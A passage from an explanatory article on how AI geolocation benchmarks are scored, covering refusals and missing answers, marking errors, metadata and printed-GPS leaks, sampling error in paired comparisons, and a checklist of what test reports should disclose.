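| IDEFICS 80B | 75.5% | 5.0% | 70.1% |

OpenAI's o3 has the highest country accuracy of the 25 models in the study but is far behind GPT-4.1 in accuracy within 1 km. The country and distance columns probably treat missing answers differently. Most of o4-mini's failures were refusals, so its country accuracy could hardly be much above 39% if refusals counted as wrong countries. The distance column seems to count refusals as misses. IDEFICS mostly failed to give coordinates, but it could still have named a country without them.

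Some of the failure rates are also doubtful. The study reports a 0% failure rate for two Gemma models but also describes them as consistently failing to produce a direct geographic prediction. Its leaderboard lists only 22 of the 25 models because it drops those with no guesses within 1 km or a failure rate above 90%, so it doesn't show how badly the other three did.

One can calculate how much the missing answers could matter. Suppose a model answers $n$ of $N$ questions and gets $k$ right. If it had to answer all of them and kept its existing answers, its accuracy would satisfy

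$$\frac{k}{N} \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{k + (N-n)}{N}$$

For o4-mini within 1 km, this range runs from 24% to about 85%, assuming its failure rate on those photos was close to its average. The result therefore mostly reflects how often o4-mini refuses rather than whether it can locate the photos.

The same is true of GPT-5.2 in GeoGuesser Bench. It averaged 1,243 points across all 80 chosen places but 4,324 on the 23 it answered. To match GPT-5.4's overall average, it would have needed to average about 4,180 points on the 57 places it declined, which is unlikely if those were the harder ones.

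Scoring only the answered places has the opposite fault of rewarding a model for answering only when it is sure. By that measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro would come first on the chosen places with 4,999 points, although it answered only 18 of the 80. It is best to report both scores and the number of missing answers. For distances, a tester can count each missing answer as infinitely far away and report the median, which stays finite if the model answers more than half the questions.

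A prompt that requires a guess prevents many missing answers, as GPT-4V's results in LLMGeo showed. Jiang and colleagues used such a prompt for the general models but ran the specialised model GLOBE with its own prompt. GLOBE gave no usable location for 495 of the 5,000 OpenStreetView-5M images. It outputs a city and country instead of coordinates, so some of these failures may come from the service that looked up the names.

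### Marking errors and accidental hints

A marking program that requires an exact match can also reject correct answers, such as "USA" for "United States". A looser rule that accepts any reply containing the right name would mark "not Kenya" correct for a scene in Kenya. Mao and colleagues required an exact match but ignored capitalization and punctuation, and they listed accepted alternatives for each answer. They then checked the program's decisions and found no correct answers rejected or wrong answers accepted.

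The scoring program can also misread coordinates. If a reply gives the longitude of Santiago, Chile, as "70.7° W" and the program drops the "W", the guess lands in the Indian Ocean, about 11,500 km away. One error like this would hardly affect the median, but it could add more than 100 km to the mean error of 100 guesses.

Other faults make the test too easy. Screenshots must leave out Street View's address box and road labels, as those in GeoGuesser Bench do, and testers usually delete the image file's metadata too. Willison (2025) describes a trial in which o3 rejected false coordinates, but a model might still use true ones.

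Some dashcams print coordinates on the picture itself, and deleting the metadata doesn't remove them. Jiang and colleagues found GPS text in 274 of their 5,000 OpenStreetView-5M images. This text probably explains why Qwen2.5-VL-7B placed 4.4% of the images within 1 km of their true location but only 4.9% within 25 km. A model that worked out locations from the scenery would normally place many more images within 25 km than within 1 km.

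However, the text can't explain Gemini's lead in country accuracy. Even if Gemini got all 274 images right by reading the coordinates, its accuracy on the others would still be 64.5%, compared with 66.4% overall.

Testing models on different questions can also favour one of them. According to Epoch AI, some expensive models received 20 images on GeoBench. If those images happen to be easy, the models will look better than they are. A fair comparison uses only the images that both models received.

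### Sampling error

Suppose one model names the right country for 89 of 100 images and another for 86. If each model saw its own random sample, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{100} + \frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{100}} \approx 0.047$$

or 4.7 percentage points. The observed lead is only 3 points, and the true difference could plausibly be anything from 6 points in favour of the second model to 12 points in favour of the first.

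Most tests give both models the same images, which usually makes the comparison more precise. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements matter. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the first model gets right, $c$ the number that only the second gets right, and $N$ the total. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

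In the example, $b - c$ must be 3, but the scores don't reveal $b$ and $c$ themselves.

| Only the first model right | Only the second model right | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 14 | 11 | 5.0 |

In the last row, the models never fail on the same image, and using the same images gives no gain in precision. In practice, the models will probably share some failures, since some images are hard for every model.

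Even the first row is weak evidence that the first model is better. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and all three would favor the same model a quarter of the time. For a 3-point lead to equal two standard errors, the test would need about 970 images per model if the models were tested on separate samples, or about 310 if they were tested on the same images and disagreed as often as in the second row.

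These formulas assume that the images are independent, but they often aren't. If one photographer took 50 of them on the same road, a model that recognises the road may get all 50 right. Jiang and colleagues allowed for this with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. They drew photographers instead of single images and included all of each chosen photographer's test images. This gave a 95% interval of 61.2% to 71.8% for Gemini's country accuracy on the 5,000 images. With 5,000 independent images, the interval would have been about a quarter as wide, so the sample was about as informative as 300 independent images.

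They also used the same resamples for every system, which shows how much a paired comparison can help. With photographers separated, PLONK trailed Gemini by 19.5 points, and the margin of error was about 3.3 points. Treating the two systems' results as independent would widen that margin to about 8.3 points.

Anthropic labels the intervals on its geolocation chart as 95% confidence intervals, but Mao and colleagues' main table does not explain its margins of error. The table gives Claude Opus 4.8's championship average as 4,352 ± 128, while the text gives the standard error as about 200. Readers could easily mistake the table's margins for standard errors or 95% intervals and think the scores more precise than they are.

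### The minimum to disclose

A report on a geolocation test should include at least:

- the source of the images, how the testers selected them, and the dates when people took and published them
- any known overlap with training or search data, counted separately for identical images, nearby places and photographers
- the exact model versions, test dates, settings, tools and full prompt, including whether the model had to guess
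- the number of images each model received, and how many replies were abstentions, refusals or unreadable
- the score with missing answers counted as failures, and the score on answered images alone
- the rules for matching names and reading coordinates, and any check of the marking by hand
- the steps taken to remove metadata, screen labels and printed coordinates
- the uncertainty of each score, with an explanation of how the testers calculated it
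- each model's result on each image, so that others can compare two models on the same images
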